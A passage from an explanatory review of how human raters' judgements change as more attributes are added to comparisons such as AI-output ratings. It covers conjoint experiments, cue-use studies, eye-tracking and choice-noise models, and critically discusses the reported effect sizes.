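| Safety | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Completeness | 0 | +0.10 |
| Relevance | 0 | +0.10 |
| Clarity | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Tone | −0.10 | +0.10 |

At each step the rater needs only the running tally, how far one output leads on the current attribute, and that attribute's weight. A seventh attribute would add a step but nothing more to remember. The order of the attributes doesn't affect the final tally if the rater finishes, but it can change the choice of a rater who stops early. Stopping after accuracy leaves B far ahead, but a rater who started with safety and stopped there would choose A.

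Few people multiply weights in their heads. A rater probably keeps a vague sense of which answer is winning, and each attribute they weigh adds some error to it. If the errors are independent and of similar size, their combined spread grows with the square root of the number of attributes, so going from six attributes to twelve increases it by about 41%. Judgements would then get gradually worse as attributes are added, with no sudden failure at the fifth or the eighth.

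Writing the comparison down removes most of the remaining load on memory. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin told Joseph Priestley that he made hard decisions by listing the reasons for and against in two columns over several days, then striking out items that balanced each other. He explained that the reasons are never all in mind at once. In the painkiller example, B's lead on clarity cancels A's lead on tone. The rater can cross out both, ignore the two ties and compare a lead of 0.60 on accuracy with one of 0.50 on safety.

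A conjoint table already lists the attributes for the rater, much as Franklin's columns listed pros and cons. If the answer is two pages of prose, a rater who wants to check its completeness again has to reread it. Short notes on each attribute, written while reading, would help more than having the text on the screen.

### Attributes that change each other's meaning

A running tally works only if each attribute's contribution is final when the rater adds it. In the table, clarity earns B 0.10. But if B had the pharmacology wrong, clear wording would make the answer more dangerous, because the patient would be more likely to understand the bad advice and follow it. A rater who had already credited B for clarity would have to change that entry.

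Other conditions can add to this one. Clear but wrong advice does less harm if the answer also tells the patient to ask a pharmacist. How much that referral matters depends on the patient, since some painkillers taken with blood-pressure tablets are especially dangerous for people with kidney disease. The rater now has to consider accuracy, clarity, the referral and the patient's kidney health together, because the importance of each depends on the others.

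Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how complex a problem of this kind people can handle in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, for instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones by a wider margin when the cakes are carrot than when they are chocolate. If the difference between those margins were larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction would be three-way, and so on.

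The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. Each problem showed invented results as a bar chart beside an incomplete verbal description, and participants chose the wording that matched the chart. Every variable had only two values. To keep harder problems from simply having more to read, the researchers compared two two-way interactions with one three-way interaction. Both versions had eight bars and about the same amount of text. They made a similar comparison between two three-way interactions and one four-way interaction.

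Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process together. The participants had the chart in front of them, so having the information in writing evidently did not remove this limit, although it does for a simple tally.

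The University of Queensland went further when it announced the study in *How much information is too much information?* (2005), stating that most humans cannot represent relations between more than four variables. The study tested thirty academics reading bar charts, which is weak evidence for a claim about most humans. The general public would probably do worse on these charts, but a pharmacist may find the painkiller problem much easier than a four-way chart, because they have learned to see kidney disease, painkillers and blood-pressure tablets as one familiar pattern.

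Halford and colleagues also chose problems that are hard to split into smaller ones, but many judgements can be split. For example, a reviewer can check the dose first and, if it is wrong, reject the answer without considering clarity. The limit of four applies to attributes that a rater must consider together. A form with ten attributes could stay well within that limit if most of them contribute independently and the rest depend on each other only in pairs.

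### How many cues experts use

Researchers have also studied how much information experts use when they are free to use all of it. In a typical study, a doctor or stockbroker judges many cases, each described by the same list of cues, such as test results or company earnings. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the cues to the judgements. A cue with an estimated weight near zero seems to have had little influence on the judgements.

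Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, reviewed research on human judgment and found that about three cues usually accounted for most of the predictable variation in a judge's answers. When judges stated how much each cue mattered to them, they overstated the importance of minor cues and understated that of the few dominant ones.

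Expertise doesn't seem to have much effect on how many cues a person uses. In *How Much Information Does an Expert Use? Is It Relevant?*, Shanteau (1992) compared experts with novices in several professions and argued that experts don't necessarily use more cues but are better at picking the relevant ones.

A rater who used every attribute could produce the same result, so these three cues may not reflect a memory limit. Suppose a rater perfectly applies the six weights from the painkiller example to answers whose scores vary equally and independently on all six attributes. Each attribute's share of the variation in the total scores is then its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Accuracy accounts for 44%, safety for 30% and completeness for 11%. Together, these three attributes explain 85% of the variation, even though the rater used all six.

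The same arithmetic could explain some of the judges' apparent lack of self-knowledge. In the example, tone has a weight of 0.10 but explains only 5% of the variation. A rater who truthfully reported that weight would seem to exaggerate tone's importance if a researcher compared the report with the 5%. Still, accepting a rater's word that they considered everything on the form would be unwise.

A judge who relies on two or three cues can still be accurate if those cues provide most of the useful information. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, combined results from 249 judgement tasks reported in 86 articles and found that people's judgements were, on average, fairly accurate. In safety review, though, a fatal omission that occurs in one answer out of 200 explains almost none of the variation in a rater's scores. A rater could therefore score well in a study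 of this kind whether or not they would notice the omission.

### Where the limits of six and eight come from

People who design conjoint surveys often limit them to six or eight attributes. Sawtooth Software, whose programs are widely used for commercial conjoint research, discusses the limit of eight in *Number of Attributes/Levels/Tasks in CBC*, a help page for its choice-based conjoint product. In the company's opinion, more than about eight attributes "may confuse respondents" and lead to superficial answers. The company adds that a general limit is difficult to establish because the right number depends on how motivated and knowledgeable the respondents are, how long the descriptions are and whether the survey uses graphics.

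Sawtooth Software cites data on how many questions a survey can include, but offers no comparable analysis for the eight attributes. Its 1996 analysis of 21 datasets found that respondents could reliably answer at least 20 choice questions, though the company now recommends fewer, partly because online respondents seem less patient.

The limit of six is stated more confidently, though its basis is less certain. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a free platform for conjoint surveys that accepts at most six attributes. Brauner calls this limit "established practical guidance", arguing that beyond six, fatigue rises sharply and the survey needs many more respondents. He supports both claims with a single earlier work, which he also cites for the Orme heuristic, a rule of thumb for sample size. Orme co-wrote the Sawtooth paper on how many questions to ask, so the figures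 of six and eight may come from the same group of practitioners.

Only fatigue relates to what a person can weigh. The number of respondents affects statistical precision, and the usual form of Orme's rule for choosing it depends on the number of questions, the number of options in each and the largest number of values for any attribute, but not on the number of attributes.

The limits of six and eight attributes are cautious habits of survey designers, and neither derives from Miller's seven or Cowan's four. Published studies don't follow either limit closely. One design that Clayton and colleagues replicated had 13 attributes, and its repeat consistency wasn't unusually low, though respondents may still have skipped half the rows. Sawtooth Software advises trying a questionnaire on real respondents before settling on its length.

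## What happens to choices when attributes are added

Researchers can test directly whether extra attributes worsen people's judgement by adding some and seeing how the choices change. Political scientists have done this with conjoint tables, mainly to find out how many rows a survey can include. Even with more than 20 rows, people's choices still depended on the attributes that mattered most to them. But these results are averages over many people, and an average can stay stable even when many individual choices are inattentive or mistaken.

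### How a conjoint experiment measures an effect

Suppose researchers want to know how much the view matters to people choosing a hotel room. They show each person a table describing two rooms and ask which they prefer. A computer draws every attribute of both rooms at random, so rooms with an ocean view are no cheaper or larger on average than rooms with a mountain view. If people choose 60% of the ocean-view rooms they see and 40% of the mountain-view rooms, the view accounts for the 20-percentage-point difference.

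This difference is the view's AMCE. To estimate it from the choices, researchers must assume that earlier tables don't affect later choices and that the order of the options doesn't matter (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026).

An AMCE of 0.20 is larger than it sounds, because the maximum for an attribute with two equally likely values is 0.50. Both rooms have the same value in half of the pairs, so the attribute can't affect the choice in those pairs. In the example, raters choose the ocean-view room in 70% of the pairs where only one room has an ocean view.

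### Masking and filler attributes

Adding attributes to a table can change the effect of those already there, even if people read everything carefully. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, call this masking. A voter who sees a candidate's party but not their policies may use the party to guess the policies. Once the table includes the policies, the voter no longer has to guess, and the party matters less. So if an experiment gives some people a short table and others a long one, a difference in effects doesn't necessarily mean that people read the long one less carefully.

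The same could happen with AI outputs. Suppose a confident tone makes raters 2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, and accuracy makes them 30 points more likely. Suppose also that raters assume confident answers are 40 points more likely to be accurate. If a table shows tone but not accuracy, the measured effect of tone is 2 + 0.4 × 30, or 14 points. If the table shows both, the effect is 2 points. Both figures are correct, but the 14 points include the effect of raters inferring accuracy from tone.

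Adding rows therefore reduces masking, but it also gives people more reason to satisfice, which means taking shortcuts to an answer that is good enough. Bansak and colleagues cite Miller for an upper limit of about nine pieces of information in working memory, and they expected 20 per candidate to push people towards shortcuts. If people ignore the table completely in a share p of choices, every effect shrinks to 1 − p times its full size. An effect that shrinks as rows are added could come from less masking or from more satisficing.

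To separate the two, Bansak and colleagues used filler attributes, which make the table longer but give no information about the attributes under study. They tested possible fillers by showing people a profile with only the core attributes and asking them to guess the rest. If people's guesses about an attribute hardly depended on the core attributes, it could serve as a filler, because adding it shouldn't change the core effects through masking.

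### Senate candidates with irrelevant fillers

The first study described candidates for the US Senate by four core attributes: party, age, and positions on same-sex marriage and health care. The researchers recruited 2,489 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guess 16 other attributes. Five passed the test because no core attribute shifted the guesses about them by more than 7 percentage points. The researchers had planned a limit of 5 points and raised it after seeing the guesses, but before running the main experiment.

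Most of the fillers, such as the name of a famous relative, were unlikely to affect anyone's vote. In three further surveys on Mechanical Turk, 4,097 people made 15 choices each, with between 0 and 35 fillers in the table. The researchers had planned to stop at five fillers, but when five made little difference, they added others that they hadn't tested but had good reason to think were unrelated to the core attributes. They then repeated the experiment with 2,786 people from Survey Sampling International (SSI), whose members take fewer surveys. The main analysis covered people who supported or leaned towards one of the two major parties.

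| Candidate agrees with the respondent's party on | Sample | Effect without fillers | Smallest effect reported with fillers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party affiliation | Mechanical Turk | 0.198 | 0.147 | 74% |
| Party affiliation | SSI | 0.197 | 0.146 | 74% |
| Same-sex marriage | Mechanical Turk | 0.228 | 0.190 | 83% |
| Same-sex marriage | SSI | 0.190 | 0.122 | 64% |
| Health care | SSI | 0.146 | 0.090 | 62% |

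Core attributes clearly still affected choices after fillers were added. With 25 fillers and four core attributes, SSI respondents were 14.6 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party. The weakest core effect was the penalty for being 72 years old. On Mechanical Turk, it lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 points without fillers, but with 35 fillers the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

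The table probably exaggerates the decline, because it shows the smallest result from many conditions. The own-party estimates have standard errors of roughly 0.016, and the smallest of a dozen such estimates would typically fall about 0.025 below the true effect by chance alone.

### Hotel rooms with meaningful fillers

Irrelevant rows may be easy to skip, but people usually add attributes to a rating form because those attributes matter. Bansak and colleagues therefore ran a second study, on hotel rooms, in which the fillers could affect the choice. Among 38 possible fillers, they found 18, such as pillow material, whose values people could not guess from the core attributes. Then 3,307 people on Mechanical Turk each chose one room from each of 15 pairs, with the rooms described by the four core attributes and 0 to 18 fillers.

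| Core attribute | Effect without fillers | Effect with 18 fillers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean view rather than mountain view | 0.175 | 0.082 | 47% |
| King bed and small couch rather than queen bed and large couch | 0.098 | 0.037 | 38% |
| Paid fast internet rather than free standard internet | −0.303 | −0.131 | 43% |

The fourth core attribute, which floor the room was on, made almost no difference in any condition. With six fillers, the ocean-view effect was still 0.141, and each effect kept at least two-thirds of its original size. The effects also shrank at similar rates, so internet remained the most important attribute, followed by the view and then the bed. Bansak and colleagues concluded that researchers needn't let worries about satisficing determine how many attributes they include, at least within the range tested.

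Conjoint studies in political science rarely use more than ten attributes, so the comparison with six fillers is closer to normal practice. Still, the effect shrank by more than half with 18 fillers, which is a large loss. If satisficing explained all of it, people would have ignored the 18-filler table in 53% to 62% of their choices.

### Why effects shrink even for an attentive rater

The effects could also have shrunk because the new attributes influenced the choice. When a room's price, bathroom and breakfast all matter, the view changes the choice less often, even for someone who reads every row.

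An invented example illustrates this dilution. Suppose a rater compares two rooms, and a coin toss decides whether each room has each of n amenities. The rater values all the amenities equally, reads the whole table and always picks the room with more of them, tossing a coin if the rooms tie. This rater never chooses the worse room. But one amenity can change the choice only when the rooms are tied or nearly tied on the others, which happens less often as n grows.

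With n amenities, the AMCE of each equals the chance of getting exactly n heads in 2n coin tosses. That is 27.3% with 4 amenities (4 heads in 8 tosses) and 12.0% with 22 (22 heads in 44 tosses). More generally, when attributes are independent and equally important, the spread of the total difference between two options grows with the square root of the number of attributes, so each attribute's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 4 attributes to 22 reduces each effect to about √(4/22), or 43%, of its size, close to the exact 44% for the amenities.

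| Attributes in the table | Effect for the invented rater | Share of the four-attribute effect | Ocean-view effect in the hotel study | Share of the four-attribute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.273 | 100% | 0.175 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.176 | 64% | 0.141 | 81% |
| 22 | 0.120 | 44% | 0.082 | 47% |

At 22 attributes, the hotel effects shrank about as much as they would have for a rater with perfect attention. This may be partly a coincidence, because real guests don't value everything equally. At 10 attributes, the ocean view kept 81% of its effect, more than the invented rater's amenities did, which suggests that a typical filler mattered less than a core attribute. If fillers mattered just little enough to explain that 81%, an attentive rater would keep 62% of the effect at 22 attributes. People in the study kept 47%, so they may also have satisficed to some extent. But the margin of error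 on that 47% runs from about 29% to 65%, so dilution alone could still explain the drop.

Random noise in choices would weaken dilution. If random influences on the choice varied as much as four attributes combined, going from 4 to 22 attributes would reduce each attribute's effect to √(8/26), or 55%, of its original size.

Bansak and colleagues attribute the change in the core effects to satisficing, on the grounds that the fillers rule out masking, but they don't discuss dilution. They come closest in a footnote, where they observe that people's ratings of the rooms showed a similar decline, so the limits of the response scale are unlikely to explain it. Dilution could still be the cause, because a person who has to fit 22 attributes into one rating may allow each fewer points. Their other measure, the share of variation in choices that the core attributes explain, depends on the same effects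 and would also shrink under dilution.

The stable order of the attributes doesn't show whether the cause is dilution, random inattention or a constant swapping error either, because each of these multiplies all the core effects by roughly the same factor. The order would have stayed the same even if half of the choices had been random.

The Senate study is a cleaner test of overload. Its fillers gave most people no reason to change their vote, so an attentive rater would have shown little or no dilution. The own-party effect never fell below about three-quarters of its original size, even though the tables could be much longer than the hotel ones, so irrelevant rows seem to distract people only modestly. Meaningful rows may be more tiring, as the researchers expected, but the hotel results can't show how much more. A direct test would repeat some pairs at each table length, because guessing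 makes people contradict themselves and dilution alone does not.

### Where people look in a larger table

An eye-tracking experiment at Duke University helps explain how choices can stay stable as a table grows. In July 2019, each of 122 people made 120 choices between presidential candidates. The tables had 5, 8 or 11 attributes and two or three candidates, and everyone saw each of the six combinations 20 times. A camera-based device recorded which cells each person looked at.

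In the smallest table, with 5 attributes and 2 candidates, people looked at 71% of the 10 cells, or about 7. In the largest, with 11 attributes and 3 candidates, they looked at 45% of the 33 cells, or about 15. They looked at more information in total but a smaller share of the table. For each candidate, they looked at between 3 and 4 of the 5 attributes in the small table and about 5 of the 11 in the large one.

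The third candidate caused some of the drop, by itself lowering the share of cells viewed by about ten percentage points. With 11 attributes and 2 candidates, which is closer to a pairwise comparison of AI outputs, people would have viewed about 55% of the cells, or six attributes per candidate.

The effects on people's choices changed much less. Strong support for gun control, rather than strong opposition, raised a candidate's chance of selection by 52 percentage points in the smallest table and 46 in the largest. For taxes on the wealthy, the effect rose from 41 points to 46. The advantage of Democrats over Republicans was less stable in relative terms, falling from 16 points to 10.

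People tended to look more often at the attributes that influenced their choices more. For each person in each set of 20 choices, the researchers ranked the attributes twice, once by how often the person looked at them and once by how much they affected the choices. The two rankings were positively correlated in 81% of cases, but the median correlation was only 0.32, partly because 20 choices give a noisy estimate of what matters to a person.

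*Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs* (Bansak and Jenke, 2025) describes this behaviour as bounded rationality, which means making a reasonable choice with limited effort. People concentrate on the rows that matter to them and ignore less relevant ones to keep the work manageable. In the paper's own eye-tracking experiments, people saw tables with eight attributes, some of which combined in strange ways, such as a doctor who had only finished high school. The strange combinations had little effect on where people looked or what they chose. The researchers infer that people mostly consider each attribute separately. If so, a longer table mainly gives people more attributes to add to a running tally, and they can skip the ones they expect to matter least.

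The Duke sample was small and unusual, with an average age of 31 and 86% Democrats or Democratic leaners. An eye-tracker can miss information that a person takes in through peripheral vision. A bigger problem in applying the results to AI outputs is that someone who doesn't care about a candidate's religion can skip that row, but a rater has to read a sentence of a medical answer to find out whether it matters.

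### Thirty tables in a row

People may cope with a long table once but tire of it after many repetitions. In the Duke experiment, participants looked at fewer cells as they went through each set of 20 tables, although the effects on their choices remained similar.

In a companion study on fatigue, Bansak and colleagues recruited 4,921 people from Mechanical Turk and 1,613 from SSI. Each person made 30 choices between presidential candidates described by 4 to 20 attributes, which always included education and party. On Mechanical Turk, the effects of both fell slightly after the first choice and then hardly changed.

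| Choice | Effect of education | Effect of party | Variation in choices explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.186 | 0.263 | 10.4% |
| Second | 0.152 | 0.238 | 7.9% |
| Thirtieth | 0.140 | 0.233 | 7.5% |

The SSI sample showed the same pattern. The drop after the first choice fits the eye-tracking results, in which people looked at many more cells in their first table than in later ones. They may have been learning which rows they could skip.

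These findings suggest that repetition alone doesn't ruin people's choices, but they are weaker evidence about fatigue from long texts. In the Duke experiment, the median person made 120 choices in about 35 minutes, or one every 17 seconds. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians comparing clinical answers took 127 seconds per pair, so 30 comparisons would take more than an hour.

### Fu and Li's objection

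Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, challenge the idea that effects are stable as attributes are added. They argue that a short table exaggerates the effect of each attribute it includes because it draws attention away from those it omits. In their model, a person's weights sum to 1. If the attributes in the table carry only 40% of the weight in a real decision, each counts 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as much in the experiment. Adding the missing attributes would shrink the effects back to their real size. On this account, smaller effects in a longer table are not necessarily a sign of poor attention.

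Their model measures how strongly a person values one option over another, so it suits ratings better than forced choices. Multiplying all the weights by 2.5 wouldn't change any choice by a rater without noise, because the same option would still score higher. In forced choices, dilution happens because the added attributes sometimes change which option scores higher.

The second part of the objection concerns salience. Fu and Li suppose that people give extra weight to whichever attribute differs most noticeably between the options, relative to its average level. Improving an option on one attribute can then hurt that option. Suppose two answers score 90 and 70 out of 100 for accuracy, and both score 30 for tone. The rater starts with equal weights, divides the weight of the less noticeable attribute by four, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The answers differ only in accuracy, so accuracy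 gets a weight of 0.8, and the first answer leads by 0.8 × 20, or 16 points.

Now the first answer's tone improves from 30 to 40. In relative terms, the gap in tone is larger than the gap in accuracy, so tone gets the weight of 0.8. The first answer's lead shrinks to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 12 points, even though the answer improved. In this model, adding an attribute can also change which differences stand out, and so eliminate or even reverse an effect.

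Fu and Li first tested the model on 67 published experiments about candidates' gender. The gender effect was about 0.3 percentage points smaller for each additional attribute. Because those experiments also differed in country, question and sample, the researchers ran two of their own, each with 1,200 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to see tables with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 attributes. In the first experiment, they judged six pairs of candidates with randomly drawn values. In the second, they judged five pairs, and the researchers kept the two candidates' values close on several attributes. For example, a candidate aged 52 was paired only with one aged 40 or 60. The effects below are differences in support on a scale from 1 to 10, with standard errors in brackets.

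| Attributes | Male rather than female, first experiment | Male rather than female, second experiment | Aged 75 rather than 40, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 (0.063) | 0.453 (0.101) | −1.340 (0.101) |
| 4 | 0.098 (0.068) | 0.098 (0.099) | −0.830 (0.107) |
| 6 | 0.031 (0.067) | 0.153 (0.107) | −0.566 (0.107) |
| 8 | −0.081 (0.071) | 0.103 (0.097) | −0.551 (0.112) |
| 10 | −0.018 (0.069) | 0.272 (0.109) | −0.394 (0.110) |

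Fu and Li interpret the first column as showing a reversal at eight attributes, and they take the lack of one in the second experiment as support for the role of salience. The evidence for a reversal is weak. The margin of error on −0.081 runs from about −0.22 to 0.06, so the true effect could easily be zero or slightly positive. If the first experiment didn't establish a reversal, the lack of one in the second is little evidence of what causes one. The second experiment also doesn't show a steady decline, since its longest table produced the second-largest effect.

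Even the positive effect with two attributes may be less certain than it looks. The regressions for the first experiment contain 30,205 ratings, but 1,200 people rating both candidates in six pairs would give only 14,400, about half as many. If each rating appears twice, the real standard errors are about 40% larger, and chance could explain that effect too.

The penalty for being 75 is better evidence that effects shrink. It fell at every step, and with 10 attributes it was only 29% of its size with 2. But the added rows were real political attributes, such as tax policy and military service, not tested fillers. People who saw only age and gender may have used age to guess a candidate's views. The decline could therefore come from less masking, from dilution, from satisficing or from a mixture of them.

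Fu and Li also reanalysed the hotel data and found that the estimated effects of minor attributes, such as the menu and the closet, changed sign and rank as the table grew. They acknowledge that few of these estimates were statistically significant, and an attribute with almost no effect will often change sign by chance. The estimates for the view and the internet connection stayed stable, so the two research teams agree about the attributes that matter most. They disagree more about design. Bansak and colleagues see little harm in a long table, while Fu and Li advise leaving out anything irrelevant, because a surprising row may attract undeserved attention.

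### From a stable average to a single verdict

An AMCE averages over people as well as pairs, so a panel can appear to use attributes that many of its members ignored. Suppose ten attributes are equally important, but each rater considers only two, picked at random. With two-valued attributes, every attribute would have an AMCE of 0.075, so all ten would seem to influence the choice even though no rater used more than two. If the differences between options follow a bell curve instead, each rater would pick the option with the better total across all ten attributes in only about 65% of pairs.

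Skipping attributes changes a rater's choices much less when the skipped attributes are the least important ones. This calculation uses the six weights from the painkiller example and again assumes that differences between answers follow a bell curve and vary equally and independently on each attribute. A rater who used only accuracy, safety and completeness would choose the same answer as a rater who used all six in about seven pairs out of eight. The people in the eye-tracking experiment also seem to have skipped mostly the less important attributes, which may be why their choices changed so little.

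Averages can also remain stable while people contradict themselves. In the conjoint studies by Clayton and colleagues, respondents repeated their choices only about 75% of the time. But a safety decision may depend on one rater's single choice. Suppose a table has a row showing whether an answer contains a dangerous drug interaction, and half of the answers do. Six raters in ten read the row and always choose the safe answer, while the other four skip it. The AMCE of that row would be 0.30, about as large as the strongest effect in the hotel study, and a researcher would rightly conclude that raters care a lot about safety. But when one answer is dangerous and the other is safe, the four who skip the row will choose the dangerous one half the time if nothing else reveals the danger, so one choice in five will be wrong.

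## Noisy choices and ignored attributes

Raters who skip a row of a table can produce the same AMCE as raters who read it but choose erratically. Economists who study transport, the environment and health try to distinguish these two groups. In their discrete choice experiments, people choose between options such as train tickets or medical treatments, laid out much like the profiles in a conjoint table. The economists fit a weighted-sum model with a noise term to estimate both what people value and how erratically they choose.

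Studies in this field usually include few attributes. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a review of 50 studies, reports a median of five attributes and a range of four to seven. The findings are therefore better evidence about choices with six attributes than about choices with twenty.

### Letting the noise vary

In the simple model of a choice between two outputs, s was a single number, and a larger s meant less noise. To study how the design of a task affects noise, economists make s depend on features of the task:

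s = exp(γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + …)

Each z measures a feature, such as the number of attributes beyond a baseline, and each γ is estimated from the choices. In the baseline task every z is zero, so s is 1. A negative γ means the feature adds noise. If γ were −0.12 for each extra attribute, three extra attributes would cut s to exp(−0.36), or about 0.7.

Suppose one option's value is 1 higher than the other's. A rater picks the better option 73% of the time at s = 1 and 67% at s = 0.7. If the errors are independent from one showing to the next, the rater makes the same choice on two showings 61% of the time at s = 1 and 56% at s = 0.7.

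A researcher who overlooked the extra noise would assume that s is still 1 and calculate a value difference of 0.7 from the 67%. They would wrongly conclude that people care less about the attributes, when people care as much as before but choose less consistently.

Noise shrinks every estimated weight by the same factor, so the ratios between weights stay the same. In the painkiller example, weights of 0.30 on accuracy and 0.10 on tone would appear as 0.21 and 0.07, still three to one. Economists often report such a ratio as willingness to pay, the amount of money people would give up for a particular improvement. If a longer table halved the weight on safety but left the others unchanged, extra noise could not explain the difference.

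The model also accounts for dilution, which makes AMCEs shrink in longer tables even when raters are perfectly attentive. It includes the differences on every attribute in the table, so adding an attribute doesn't automatically lower the estimated weights of the others. But if the analyst leaves out something that influenced the choices, its influence will look like noise.

Estimates of how much people value attributes can shift for statistical reasons alone. In *Using Choice Experiments to Estimate Consumer Valuation*, Gao, Yu and House (2009) simulated consumers who had fixed preferences and never got tired. The researchers had them choose between pairs of products with two to five attributes, then estimated their willingness to pay from those choices. The estimates were mostly too high, and the errors were generally larger with five attributes, although the pattern depended on how the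 researchers had composed the pairs. So if estimated values change after a survey adds attributes, that doesn't prove respondents struggled.

### Which parts of a task add noise

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, used a model with variable noise to study how complexity affects the consistency of choices. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, systematically varied five features of a travel survey: the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of values each attribute could take, the range of those values, and the number of choices per person. They found that all five affected the noise in people's choices, but found no systematic effect on willingness to pay. This is what we would expect if a harder task makes people's judgement less consistent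 without changing their priorities, at least on average.

Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal*, varied the number of options and choices but not the number of attributes. They concluded that five options per choice and six choices per survey were best. Unlike Caussade and colleagues, they found that these numbers could also change willingness to pay. Their limit of six choices seems strict given the fatigue study by Bansak and colleagues, in which effects hardly changed between the second choice and the thirtieth.

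Comparing the features requires some care, because an extra attribute adds less to read than an extra option. A sixth attribute adds two cells to a table with two options, and a third option then adds six. Pairwise comparisons fix the number of options at two, so the designer of a rating task mostly has to decide how many attributes and how many comparisons to include.

Survey response rates suggest that adding attributes burdens people more than adding choices. *Discrete Choice Experiment Response Rates* (Watson, Becker and de Bekker-Grob, 2016) combined the response rates of many health surveys and found that they depended on the survey's mental burden and its relevance to the people invited. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes the details. The analysis included 64 postal surveys, which averaged 5.3 attributes and a 50.4% response rate. Surveys with five, six, or seven or more attributes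 had lower response rates than surveys with two to four. Response rates did not rise or fall steadily with the number of choices. Surveys with fewer or more than eight choices had higher response rates than those with exactly eight. Watson and colleagues advise researchers who want to reduce the burden to focus on the number of attributes.

These surveys also differed in subject and in the people invited, so the attributes may not have caused all of the difference. A refusal is also different from a noisy choice, and losing people can make the remaining choices look better. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents decide whether to choose among three, four or six options. About 30% took the largest sets, and people whose earlier choices were least noisy were the most likely to do so. If an optional rating task gets longer and its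 results stay steady, this may be partly because the less steady raters have left.

How the options differ can matter as much as how many attributes they have. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that two options are easier to compare when they are more similar on each attribute and when one comes closer to matching or beating the other on every attribute. In the painkiller example, Answer B leads by 0.70 on accuracy and clarity together, and Answer A leads by 0.60 on safety and tone, so the rater has to weigh these large differences against each other to find B's net lead of 0.10. If the answers instead differed only by B's lead of 0.10 on clarity, the simple model with s fixed at 1 would still give B a 52.5% chance of being chosen, but a real rater would surely find the comparison much easier. Noise therefore varies from pair to pair, even when the number of attributes stays the same.

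### A zero weight and a small weight

Attribute non-attendance means leaving an attribute out of the decision, as if its weight were zero. In practice, this can look almost the same as giving the attribute a small weight. But a rater who gives safety a small weight will still react if one answer is dangerous enough, unlike a rater who ignores safety.

Telling a small weight from no weight by a rater's choices alone can take a great deal of data. For example, when two answers differ only by one point in tone, a rater with s = 1 picks the better-toned answer 52.5% of the time if tone has a weight of 0.10, and 50% of the time if it has no weight. Shrinking the margin of error to the size of that difference would take about 1,500 such choices. A much steadier rater, with s = 10, would pick the better-toned answer 73% of the time at the same 0.10 weight, and about 20 choices would be enough.

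Economists also disagree about why people ignore attributes. Some see this non-attendance as a sign the survey is too hard. Others think people sensibly ignore what doesn't matter to them, as they do when they shop. In *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, Hess (2014) takes the second view and tests it with 916 rail travellers.

Each traveller made eight choices among three journeys that differed in fare, travel time, seat reservation, wifi and ticket flexibility. Hess then asked which of the last three attributes they had ignored. 24% said they had considered everything, and about 66% said they had ignored wifi. In a second round of six choices, he removed the attributes each traveller claimed to have ignored.

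If the extra rows had distorted people's judgement, the values they placed on the remaining attributes should have changed in the second round. Hess found no systematic change, although in one comparison the value of wifi fell by more than half. He concluded that researchers should include every attribute that may be relevant, until the burden on respondents becomes a problem. The test is fairly mild, because five attributes are not many. Everyone also saw the longer table first, in the same sitting, so habits from the first round could have carried over.

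### Asking people, modelling their choices and tracking their eyes

Hess's survey also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's own reports of what they ignored. He estimated how much extra fare each group would pay for each feature.

| Feature | People who said they considered it | People who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible ticket | £4.31 | £1.36 |
| Reserved seat | £5.67 | £1.11 |
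| Free wifi | £5.02 | £1.00 |

All three values in the last column were clearly above zero. Perhaps many of the travellers who said "ignored" meant "not very important". But the values are group averages, and a minority who did value the attribute could produce nearly the same result. If one in five of the people who claimed to ignore wifi valued it as much as everyone else, and the rest gave it no weight, the average would still be about £1.

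Researchers can also infer from people's choices which attributes they ignored. With K attributes, there are 2^K possible sets of attributes a person might use, so six attributes give 64 sets, ranging from all six to none, which means choosing at random. A statistical model estimates how common each set is and how likely each person is to be using it. *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper, 2018) applied such a model in two consumer studies. Most people used only three or four of the six attributes, and almost nobody used all six.

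Such models have trouble with small weights. Yegoryan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that didn't account for differences in taste overstated non-attendance, because they classified people who cared a little about an attribute as ignoring it. Their model allows for differences in taste, which should reduce the problem, but it can't recover a weight that is too small to affect a person's few recorded choices.

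Eye-tracking records where people look, without relying on their memory or a model of choice. *Lost in the crowd* (Spinks and Mortimer, 2016) tracked the eyes of 32 people at an Australian university as they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither. Each person made eight choices, four about joint pain and four about insomnia, with three to eight attributes. The table shows how many people looked at every attribute for at least one of the medicines.

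| Number of attributes | Joint pain | Insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | not tested |
| 6 | not tested | 56% |
| 8 | 53% | 50% |

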